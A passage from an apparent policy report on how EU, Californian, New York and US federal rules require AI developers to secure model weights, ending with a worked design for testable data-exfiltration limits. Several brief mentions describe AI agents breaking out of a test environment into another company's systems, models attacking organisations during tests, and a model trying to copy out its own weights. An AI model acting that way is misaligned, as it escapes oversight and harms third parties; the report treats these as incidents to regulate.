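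Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but only with the duties that the standard covers. A standard on encrypting stored weights, for example, would not create a presumption that the developer meets its duties on insider threats.

The Code's legal effect is weaker than that of a harmonised standard. Developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists, and the third draft called it a "bridge" to one. But Samwald and colleagues state among the Code's objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Maiziere's briefing for the British technology industry, *EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), said of the third draft that following the Code can provide a presumption of conformity, but the Act reserves that effect for harmonised standards.

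Signing still has practical value. The Commission can assess a signatory against a text that both sides know, and the Act requires it to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers that don't sign can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. They have to persuade the Commission that those methods are adequate.

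A security level could also gain legal force in Europe this way, without a new law. If a standards body wrote SL3 as a set of requirements and the Commission accepted it as a harmonised standard, companies that met it would be presumed secure enough unless the AI Office proved otherwise, even if the standard were weak.

### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta is still subject to Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, but it has given up the easiest way of showing that it complies.

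The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act but kept the August 2026 start date for enforcement against model developers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, will now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

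The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem and restrict a model's availability. The Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

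The AI Office has used its power to demand information from more than 30 companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release, including how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports that companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

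The Commission did not at first name the recipients. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them, after both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request for information is an early step and doesn't imply that a company has broken the law, but a company can be fined for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer.

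These powers are better suited to testing what a model can do than how well a company guards it. An evaluator who uses a model over the internet can learn a lot about its hacking abilities but almost nothing about who can copy its weights. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but it falls under the rules for certain AI systems, not the rules for models. The AI Office will therefore depend heavily on what companies write about their weight security. The office is also small for the task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36.

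Insiders can make up for some of this. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and compliance staff at model developers, who know whether a company's practice matches its Model Report. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also complain to the office if they suspect a breach of Article 55.

Reporting duties help only if the regulator receives the report. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

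The Commission faces political pressure both for and against firm enforcement. Soares reports that researchers and civil society groups urged it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI, one of those groups, argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. President Trump had threatened the EU over a fine against Google under a different law, and most of the developers that Article 55 covers are American.

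### What California requires

California considered requiring AI developers to secure their models before it settled on a disclosure requirement. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorised access, including by the sophisticated, persistent hackers that governments employ. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost regardless of how they were used.

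Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with no product could therefore train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework.

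A large frontier developer must write, implement, follow and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This includes tampering as well as theft, so in that respect it is broader than RAND's weight levels. The law applies once training begins, so it also covers models that a company uses only internally. However, the law sets no minimum level of security, and the framework need not specify an attacker, a security level or a number of people with access. The company may also leave out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version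 for five years.

The duty to follow the framework is the strongest part of the law. Once a company puts a voluntary promise in its framework, that promise becomes enforceable. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is complying. A developer can still revise its policy, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that narrowed its security standard just before a launch, as Anthropic did in May 2025, would now have to justify the change publicly, though it would not need anyone's approval.

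Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of the weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model and kept it secret, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision, but the Code of Practice would require a report within five days.

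California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 by a large developer. By comparison, the European Commission could fine a company with €2 billion in annual revenue up to €60 million. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law.

### What New York requires

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, went through a similar change. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. It would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely.

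The amended act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027. They must publish their safety frameworks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The office could matter more than the fines, because permanent staff who read every framework can notice when one company describes its weight security in much less detail than the others.

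### Attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations to Congress.

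An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain binding unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Companies reasonably object to fifty different sets of rules, but these two laws are now similar enough that one framework could largely satisfy both. SB 53 also lets California accept certain federal incident reports in place of state ones. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, it would remove a legal duty on American developers to tell the public how they protect model weights. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI would not replace that duty, because its review is voluntary.

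### A weak goal, honestly met

Suppose Arden, the imaginary developer, sets a much lower security goal than in its earlier answers. It has €2 billion in revenue and sells Arden-3, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in both California and the EU. No published model is as capable. Arden's framework promises to protect the weights against lone professional hackers, roughly the attackers that SL2 covers. It doesn't promise protection against criminal groups or Arden's own staff. Arden does everything the framework describes, and an outside tester confirms this.

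Arden has probably complied with its security duties in California, because it published its practices, followed them and told the truth. The attorney general has no obvious case against it, even if a gang could easily steal Arden-3. Arden would be in more trouble if it had promised SL3 and reached only SL2, although its weights would be no easier to steal. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less than it intends to do. New York's law will have much the same effect on Arden.

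But everyone can now read how little Arden promises. Customers can ask why, journalists can compare Arden with its rivals, and employees can object. This pressure works only if the framework is specific enough to reveal the weakness. If Arden had written that it uses "industry-leading safeguards" and restricts access to staff who need it, readers could not have told whether it meant SL2 or SL4.

If Arden has signed the Code of Practice, its Security Goal does not meet the Code's requirements, because it leaves out criminal groups and insiders. The AI Office could see this without testing any servers. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, observes that the appropriate protections depend on the Security Goal. The Code limits how far a modest goal can lower those protections by setting a minimum set of attackers that every goal must cover and by listing measures that a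 signatory must install or replace with alternatives, whatever its goal.

If Arden hasn't signed the Code, the AI Office has to show that protection against lone hackers is not "adequate" under Article 55. The Code wouldn't bind Arden, but it would be an obvious standard for comparison. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Arden could argue that its model poses less risk than its competitors' models, and the Office would have to respond with evidence.

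A developer that aims exactly at the Code's minimum is a harder case. Suppose Arden revises its goal to cover criminal groups and insiders and installs every listed measure, but leaves out states, even though Arden-3 can find software flaws that an intelligence service would value. The Code does not mention states by name, so the dispute would be over whether a state is an "expected" attacker, a judgement Arden made itself. Arden would also have met the SL3 minimum under the third draft, but the AI Office could have pointed to SL4 in that text and asked why the company had not aimed for it.

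The AI Office would still have some useful evidence, much of it from Arden. If Arden's risk assessment describes theft by a state as a danger, or if its California framework recommends that the whole industry use SL4 for models of this kind, the company will struggle to explain why it didn't expect a state to try.

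## Security standards in government contracts and export rules

Article 55 and the state laws apply to a developer whether or not it wants anything from the government. A government can also make security a condition of a benefit, such as a contract or permission to export. This usually meets less resistance than a general law, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline the benefit. The United States has attached such terms to its contracts for decades, and RAND's benchmarks refer to several of the resulting standards.

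### The government standards in RAND's benchmarks

| Level | Standard in the benchmark | What it protects | Size | How a company gains approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171 | sensitive but unclassified government information in a contractor's systems | 110 requirements | it assesses itself, posts a score and affirms compliance every year |
| SL3, for the future | CMMC Level 3 | the same kind of information, on programmes that attract capable attackers | the same 110, plus 24 | a Pentagon team inspects it (suspended since July 2026) |
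| SL4 | FedRAMP High | unclassified federal data in a commercial cloud | 410 controls | an independent assessor tests the service and the government authorises it |
| SL5 | protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI | the most sensitive classified information | no single list | clearances for the company and its staff, accredited rooms, authorised computers |

NIST SP 800-171 applies to companies that handle "controlled unclassified information", such as an engineering drawing of a missile part. Its 110 requirements cover ordinary security work, including limiting accounts, keeping logs and preparing for incidents. Defence contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

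The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for checking that contractors meet the security requirements they have agreed to. Level 1 covers basic contract information. Level 2 uses the same 110 requirements as SP 800-171, but many contractors would need a certificate from an accredited private assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to defend against persistent, well-resourced attackers. RAND listed Level 3 for "future implementation" because contracts did not yet require it in 2024.

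The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, approves cloud services for federal agencies. Its strictest baseline, High, covers data whose loss could be catastrophic, such as records that police and emergency services rely on. Many agencies can reuse one approval, which gives cloud companies a commercial reason to seek it. The process is changing, and Bertch (2026) warned contractors in *What's All The Buzz About?* that future requirements were hard to predict.

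Top Secret is the highest US classification, and Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence material that only people approved for a particular compartment may see. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for this kind of approval, on the grounds that the company's work requires classified information. A company can't apply just because it wants better security. There is no established procedure for a developer to prove "equivalent" protection for its own weights.

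The unfinished *SL5 Control Catalog* instead starts from the Pentagon's IL6 standard for cloud services that handle information classified as Secret. IL6 includes FedRAMP High and adds rules for classified systems. Secret is one step below Top Secret, so the draft starts lower than RAND's benchmark. It then adds controls suited to AI developers, including optional sets for a developer that distrusts its construction firms or regards its own AI as a possible insider threat.

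A company can meet a government standard without necessarily reaching the RAND security level that lists it. SP 800-171 is one of several dozen entries in the SL3 benchmark. A company could meet all 110 of its requirements and still let several hundred engineers work directly with the weights, because the standard does not limit how many people have access. It also does not limit how fast data can leave.

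### CMMC on hold

The Pentagon began phasing in CMMC in November 2025, starting with self-assessment. Certification by outside assessors was due a year later and Level 3 in 2027, but the department suspended both steps on 13 July 2026. It argued that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of the defence industry, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

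Contracting officials may now ask only for self-assessments and must remove the stricter terms from existing solicitations, as National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026) explains. The 110 security requirements still apply. A contractor that misreports its compliance can face a claim for defrauding the government, and two aerospace companies agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million to settle such allegations, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

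The complaints about cost come mainly from small firms. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said it had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparing for Level 2, paying an assessor and fixing any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That sum would be minor for a frontier developer. Because CMMC levels depend on the information a contractor handles, regardless of its size, a pause meant to help machine shops also benefits the largest AI companies.

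Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes. The pause was still in effect at the November hearing, so RAND's SL3 benchmark refers to an inspection that, for now, no Pentagon contract may require.

### Government data and company weights

The four standards protect government information wherever a contractor keeps it. They do not automatically apply to weights that a company trained at its own expense, because those weights belong to the company.

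Suppose Arden sells Arden-3 to a federal agency through a cloud service with FedRAMP High authorisation. Assessors have tested the service, and the agency's questions and documents are well protected there. But Arden trained the model in its own data centre, where researchers still work with the original weights, and no federal assessor has visited that site. The agency has no obvious reason to ask for a visit, because its data never goes there. A thief who wants the model would avoid the cloud service and attack Arden instead.

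In June 2026, the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed requiring the latest revision of SP 800-171 in almost all contracts that involve controlled information. The proposal keeps the same boundary, because contractors would have to protect only the information that the agency identifies on a form, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026).

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has written a contract clause specifically for language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies only if government data enters the model or comes out of it. The clause excludes certain internal systems that the contractor neither delivers to the government nor lets it use, which probably include most training clusters. Contractors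 that build on another company's model are responsible for meeting the clause, so they will need to ask the developer about security incidents and changes to the model. Some federal terms may reach developers this way, but they still concern government data.

If an agency pays a developer to train a model on the agency's sensitive records, the resulting weights may count as controlled information, and the 110 requirements would then apply to the developer's systems that hold them. The developer would still decide how to protect the underlying general-purpose model.

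One proposed Pentagon rule does cover the contractor itself, requiring companies with defence contracts above $5 million to disclose foreign ownership and influence, even if they handle nothing classified. RAND's SL4 benchmark similarly calls for vetting investors. But the Pentagon rule would generally exempt commercial products and services, which is how developers usually sell access to their models, unless a senior official decided that a particular contract was sensitive enough to require disclosure.

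### The AI Diffusion rule

Export law can set conditions for companies that never sell to the government. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Like the EU's later Code of Practice, it left out published weights and closed models weaker than the best model with published weights. Sending controlled weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies.

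The rule also set security conditions for data centres abroad. An operator that wanted large numbers of American chips could seek a standing approval instead of applying for a licence each time. In return, the operator had to meet physical, personnel and computer security requirements that drew on FedRAMP High. Cloud companies and developers badly want these chips, so the government had a strong bargaining position.

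However, an export rule governs what a company deliberately sends abroad, not what is stolen from it. The data-centre conditions could have made theft harder overseas, but would not have applied to the US sites where American developers do much of their training.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries that the rule put in a less favoured group.

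### Section 1513 of the defence act

Congress addressed model weights through procurement in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the relevant part of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. Section 1513 requires the secretary of defence to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it.

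Beyond government data, the section covers an acquired system and the components used to develop and run it, including source code, model weights, training data, and the methods and algorithms behind the model. A framework that followed this definition would protect research ideas as well as weights, and would address both tampering and theft. It could also apply to Arden's training site, which FedRAMP does not cover.

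Security must be proportional to the risk that would follow if someone stole or altered the system, with priority for the most capable models. The strictest tier must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a legal category that includes computers for intelligence work and military command. The section doesn't use RAND's levels, but this tier would probably fall around SL4 or SL5.

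The Pentagon also has grounds to choose milder requirements. Section 1513 requires it to tailor them narrowly where practicable and to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this balancing with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins". They expect the department to favour speed and urge Congress to check that it takes dangers such as tampering seriously. Some weighing of costs is sensible, given how far RAND's experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5.

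Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework and only required the department to send Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) compares the framework with CMMC, which began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took almost six years to enter contracts. At the same pace, the AI requirements would enter contracts in late 2031.

The framework also draws on a programme that is itself changing. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on its existing security programmes as far as feasible, and names CMMC as one of them. Less than a month after the progress update was due, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside certification. If the AI framework copied CMMC in its present form, developers would assess their own compliance.

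Even a strict framework would cover only systems the department acquires. A model that a developer uses only internally would fall outside the section unless the department had contracted for it. A developer that sells only through a cloud company might argue that it has no contract with the Pentagon, so the framework would need to extend its duties to contractors' suppliers.

Section 6601 of the same act requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare. Developers without federal contracts could also use the guidance, but no developer would have to follow it.

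### Proposals for fiscal 2027

Congress was still negotiating the next defence act in early December 2026. In July, a vote to open debate on the Senate's version had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and said the main disputes were over total spending and Iran.

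The Senate version of the bill includes security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents, among other AI measures, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. It would also help small firms pay for CMMC Level 2. There is no mention in the summary of a duty on developers to protect model weights. The House version would set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon and a framework for deploying models faster, according to MeriTalk.

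Two Senate bills deal with theft more directly. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, applies to companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes the theft of weights, a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, and credible evidence of a serious vulnerability to either. California's reporting duty covers far fewer thefts.

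In September Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks introduced S. 5601, which would require some Pentagon AI suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years or used a model from a company that had. Covered companies would submit the information with each bid, recertify it at least every 90 days, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours.

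These reports would give officials some of the information they have been unable to require from developers since the 2023 reporting duty ended. Like California's law, the bill would set no minimum level of security. But the Pentagon, as a customer, could use the reports to decide to give the contract to a more secure competitor.

### Which developers these conditions reach

Security conditions in a government contract bind only the companies that sign it. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced AI agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX. It left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over limits on the military use of Claude. A security condition in those agreements would not have protected the weights of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which a foreign intelligence service would want whether or not the Pentagon was a customer.

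A developer also has to find the contract worth the expense and delay of meeting its security terms. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. A company that spends billions on research could give up such a contract if the security terms slowed its work too much. Meeting conditions at around SL4, which might require new hardware and changes to data centres, could easily cost more than the contract is worth. The Pentagon would then have to pay for the security itself, soften the terms or lose the supplier.

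A developer that secures its training site to meet strict Pentagon terms also protects the public from the theft of the same weights. Crowell & Moring expects the requirements under section 1513 to influence security standards well beyond defence, because the Pentagon buys so much. The requirements would help most if they covered the places where developers train and store their models. If they covered only the service that the government uses, developers could comply by securing one more copy of the model and leaving the others as they were.

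Contract terms and export conditions do not apply to a developer that has no federal customers and does not export its model. If the developer's revenue is also small, it does not have to publish a framework under California law either.

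## Writing a security level as requirements that can be tested

When a security level is written into a contract, a statute or an export licence, someone has to decide whether a particular company meets it. The benchmarks in RAND (2024) are little help to that person, because RAND wrote them for security teams that can interpret loose phrases themselves.

A requirement is ready for auditing when two competent assessors would reach the same verdict from the same evidence. Some measures in the benchmarks already come close. Any assessor can count how many people can copy the weights and compare the number with the SL3 limit of 20. But many figures, including the deadlines for software updates, appear only as examples. A company that took ten days over a critical update, instead of seven, could argue that it still met the SL3 measure, which calls for "very frequent" updates.

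### What two assessors would accept

The table takes four phrases from the SL3 benchmark. The two assessors are imaginary, but each could defend their reading.

| Phrase | RAND's explanation | A lenient assessor accepts | A strict assessor demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "frequent compromise assessment" | none | a yearly search for intruders | a weekly search |
| "substantial funding" for simulated attacks | enough for "complicated attacks" | $50,000 | $1 million, the most an OC3 group would spend |
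| "elite external team" | "extremely capable", often with experience at leading research groups | any certified testing firm | people who have found serious flaws in major operating systems |
| "two independent security layers" | each should hold if the other fails | two security products | two defences with no shared accounts, suppliers or software |

RAND uses "frequent" for very different intervals. At SL3, guards should sweep the premises for intruders frequently, for example every hour, while "frequent" software updates at SL2 can take 21 days on production systems. RAND gives no interval for compromise assessments, which look for signs that an intruder is already inside the network.

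A government could decide how often a company must search for signs of theft based on how long an attack is likely to take. An OC3 operation can last several months, so a theft might begin and end between yearly searches. If a thief needs two months to copy the useful part of a model, a search every two weeks gives the company about four chances to notice. The government could use the attacker's budget in the same way to decide how much a company must spend on testing. A $50,000 test is weak evidence that a system can withstand a group that can spend $1 million, although testers who start with the system's design and an employee's login can achieve more with less money.

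"Elite" is harder to replace with a testable requirement because it describes people. RAND mentions experience at groups such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for unknown software flaws, but adds that a team doesn't need it. A rule that required such experience would exclude talented newcomers. A government could instead hide ten weaknesses in a practice network and accept any team that finds at least eight. Assessors would agree on the score, though they might disagree about whether the weaknesses were hard enough to find.

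The benchmark requires each independent layer to be "believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined", but it does not specify whose belief counts. A company can replace this belief with a test. It gives testers full control of one layer, including its administrators' accounts, and they try to get through the other. They then repeat the test with the layers swapped.

SL4 is even vaguer, requiring that the security team have "unreasonable" power to resist pressure from other departments and that the company spend a "nonnegligible" share of its budget on security. An auditor could not fail a company because its security team had only reasonable power. A testable version of that requirement might call for a written right to veto unsafe changes and a record of every veto that management overruled.

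### Kinds of rule

A rule can replace adjectives with numbers, but many industries write their rules differently. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American security rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, cloud services and government contractors. It also draws on a literature review and on interviews conducted between January and March 2025 with 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

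Their evidence has gaps. The interviews coincided with a change of administration, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and the case studies are all American. The researchers also had too little public data on security performance to tell which rules produce the best security. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how rules work in practice than of how many thefts they prevent.

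Mitch and colleagues distinguish four types of requirement. The table applies each of them to a room that holds model weights.

| Type | What the rule fixes | Example | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | the measure | "The room has two locked doors, and each needs a card and a code." | inspects the doors |
| Outcome-based | the result | "No unauthorised person can reach the servers." | judges whether the company's protections would work |
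| Risk-informed | how protection must grow with the threat | "The room withstands the intruders that the company can expect." | judges the company's view of the threat, then its protections |
| Mixed | some of each | "Every room has two locked doors. Rooms with the most capable models also withstand professional burglars." | inspects the doors and judges the rest |

The security levels already mix these types. SL3 is defined by an outcome, since the system has to stop OC3 attackers, but the SL3 benchmark is mostly prescriptive. A government that demanded SL3 only for dangerous models would add a risk-informed element.

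One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified information were easier to follow because they left little to interpret. Other interviewees thought that prescriptive rules were too rigid. A common complaint is that companies complete the checklist and assume that they are secure. Flexible rules let a company choose the cheapest protection that works and adopt new methods as attackers change. But the company then has to analyse its own risks, and a regulator has to judge the analysis. Small health care providers reported that they lacked the expertise to analyse their risks.

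That burden matters less in frontier AI. So few companies train frontier models that an agency could read every security plan, and those companies are large enough to afford writing one. Finding officials who can judge the plans would be harder, particularly at SL4 and SL5, where experts disagree. A regulator writing a prescriptive rule settles such a disagreement once, whereas under an outcome-based rule it comes up again at every assessment.

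### Chemical plants and payment cards

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards covered American sites that held more than a set quantity of dangerous chemicals. The federal government set 18 outcomes for these sites, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems. Each site assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a plan for achieving the outcomes, which officials reviewed. The standards therefore combined a quantity threshold for deciding which sites had to comply with a list of outcomes those sites had to achieve.

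Mitch and colleagues illustrate the advantage of requiring an outcome with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals for research. A rule that required a fence would make little sense on an open campus, where locks and access checks on the building would work better. A rule that only required the university to keep intruders away from the chemicals would allow either.

Outcome-based rules can still go out of date, because companies rely on official guidance to interpret them. A 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade, and some sites thought the guidance no longer applied to them. The chemical security programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

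After widespread fraud, a payment card industry body wrote a detailed security standard for the shops, banks and payment processors that handle card data. The standard has 12 requirements, covering matters such as network access and mapping where card data travels, and sets out how to test each one. This level of detail is practical because the companies hold the same kind of data on similar systems. A company that cannot follow a requirement as written may use an alternative if it shows that the alternative achieves the same objective.

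Frontier developers share features with both industries. Their offices, data centres and research habits vary, as chemical sites do, and a serious failure could harm outsiders. But a weight file, like a card number, is much the same kind of object at every company. This favours detailed rules for the machines that store weights, and required outcomes for matters such as insider threats, which depend on a company's size and staff. Mitch and colleagues note that rules combining the two approaches often divide them in a similar way, with fixed requirements for access controls and more freedom over insider threats.

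### One measure in full

One of the most important SL4 measures is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the place that stores the weights. In RAND's brief description, the weights sit in a protected area with few outside connections, and hardware such as low-capacity cables caps the total data that can leave, for example at 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. The researchers add that setting the threshold accurately will take more research.

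Suppose a government wants to require Arden, the imaginary developer whose Arden-3 weights take up 2 terabytes, to adopt this measure. To make the measure testable, the government has to define the asset, boundary, limit, exceptions, evidence and test.

#### The asset and the boundary

Naming "the weights of Arden-3" as the asset would leave out compressed versions, versions that researchers have trained further, and checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. Any of these might satisfy a thief. The rule should also cover encrypted copies. If Arden kept an encrypted backup outside the protected area, a thief could take as long as needed to copy it and would only have to smuggle out the key. A typical key is 32 bytes, small enough to pass through almost any data limit in an instant.

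RAND allows a developer to draw the boundary around a single machine or an entire data centre. Wherever the boundary lies, the rule has to cover every connection that crosses it, including those for maintenance, monitoring and building controls. Ordinary downloads send small acknowledgements back out, so the rule should specify that these count as outbound traffic.

The limit should apply to all protected areas combined. Suppose Arden kept copies in 20 areas and each could release 5 percent of the weights a year. A thief with access to all 20 could take a different piece from each and have the whole model within a year.

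#### The limit

An official might propose a limit of one megabyte per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. At that rate, a complete copy of two terabytes would take about 23 days. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 231 days. The 5 percent example is much stricter, allowing 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes per second.

| Limit | Time to copy all 2 terabytes | Time to copy a useful tenth | Amount that could leave in a year |
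|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days | about 16 full copies |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 23 days | about 1.6 full copies |
| 3.2 kilobytes per second | 20 years | 2 years | one-twentieth of a copy |

The third column follows RAND's advice to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, an OC3 operation of several months would have time to steal the useful part under either of the first two limits. An OC4 operation can last a year, and only the strictest limit would make the theft take longer than that, at about two years. If one-hundredth of the file were enough, the theft would take about ten weeks even under the strictest limit.

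The government should therefore write the limit as a share of the model's useful size rather than a fixed speed. It would also have to publish its method for calculating that size and update it as compression improves.

A strict limit is hard for a public service to meet. At about four bytes per token, 3.2 kilobytes per second allows roughly 800 tokens per second, enough for a few dozen simultaneous conversations. A service with millions of users would need far more. RAND's wording covers every connection at SL4, so a government that copied it would in effect require Arden to take its model off the market. The government could instead apply the limit to training and research and write a separate rule for the public service, requiring hardware that can release only the model's answers.

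#### Exceptions, evidence and test

Arden sometimes has a good reason to move a whole model, such as opening a new data centre. The SL3 benchmark already requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each such copy. The rule could add that the new site must comply before the copy arrives, and that the storage device and its encryption key must travel separately. It should also specify what happens during an outage, because an engineer who bypasses the limit, even to restore service, removes the protection.

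Evidence should let an assessor check the past as well as the day of the visit. The limit has to work all year, and a company could tidy up before an inspection. The test, on the other hand, should try to break the limit. A complete requirement might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Asset | Every copy of Arden-3, including checkpoints and compressed, further-trained or encrypted versions, and all keys that unlock them |
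| Boundary | The rooms that hold these copies for training and research, with a numbered list of all connections to anything outside |
| Limit | Hardware holds total outgoing data, across all connections and rooms, to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, and no software can raise the limit |
| Exceptions | Transfers of a whole model to a compliant site, each approved in writing by three named officers, one of them the head of security |
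| Evidence | The list of connections, the hardware's specifications, 12 months of data records that staff cannot edit, and the approvals |
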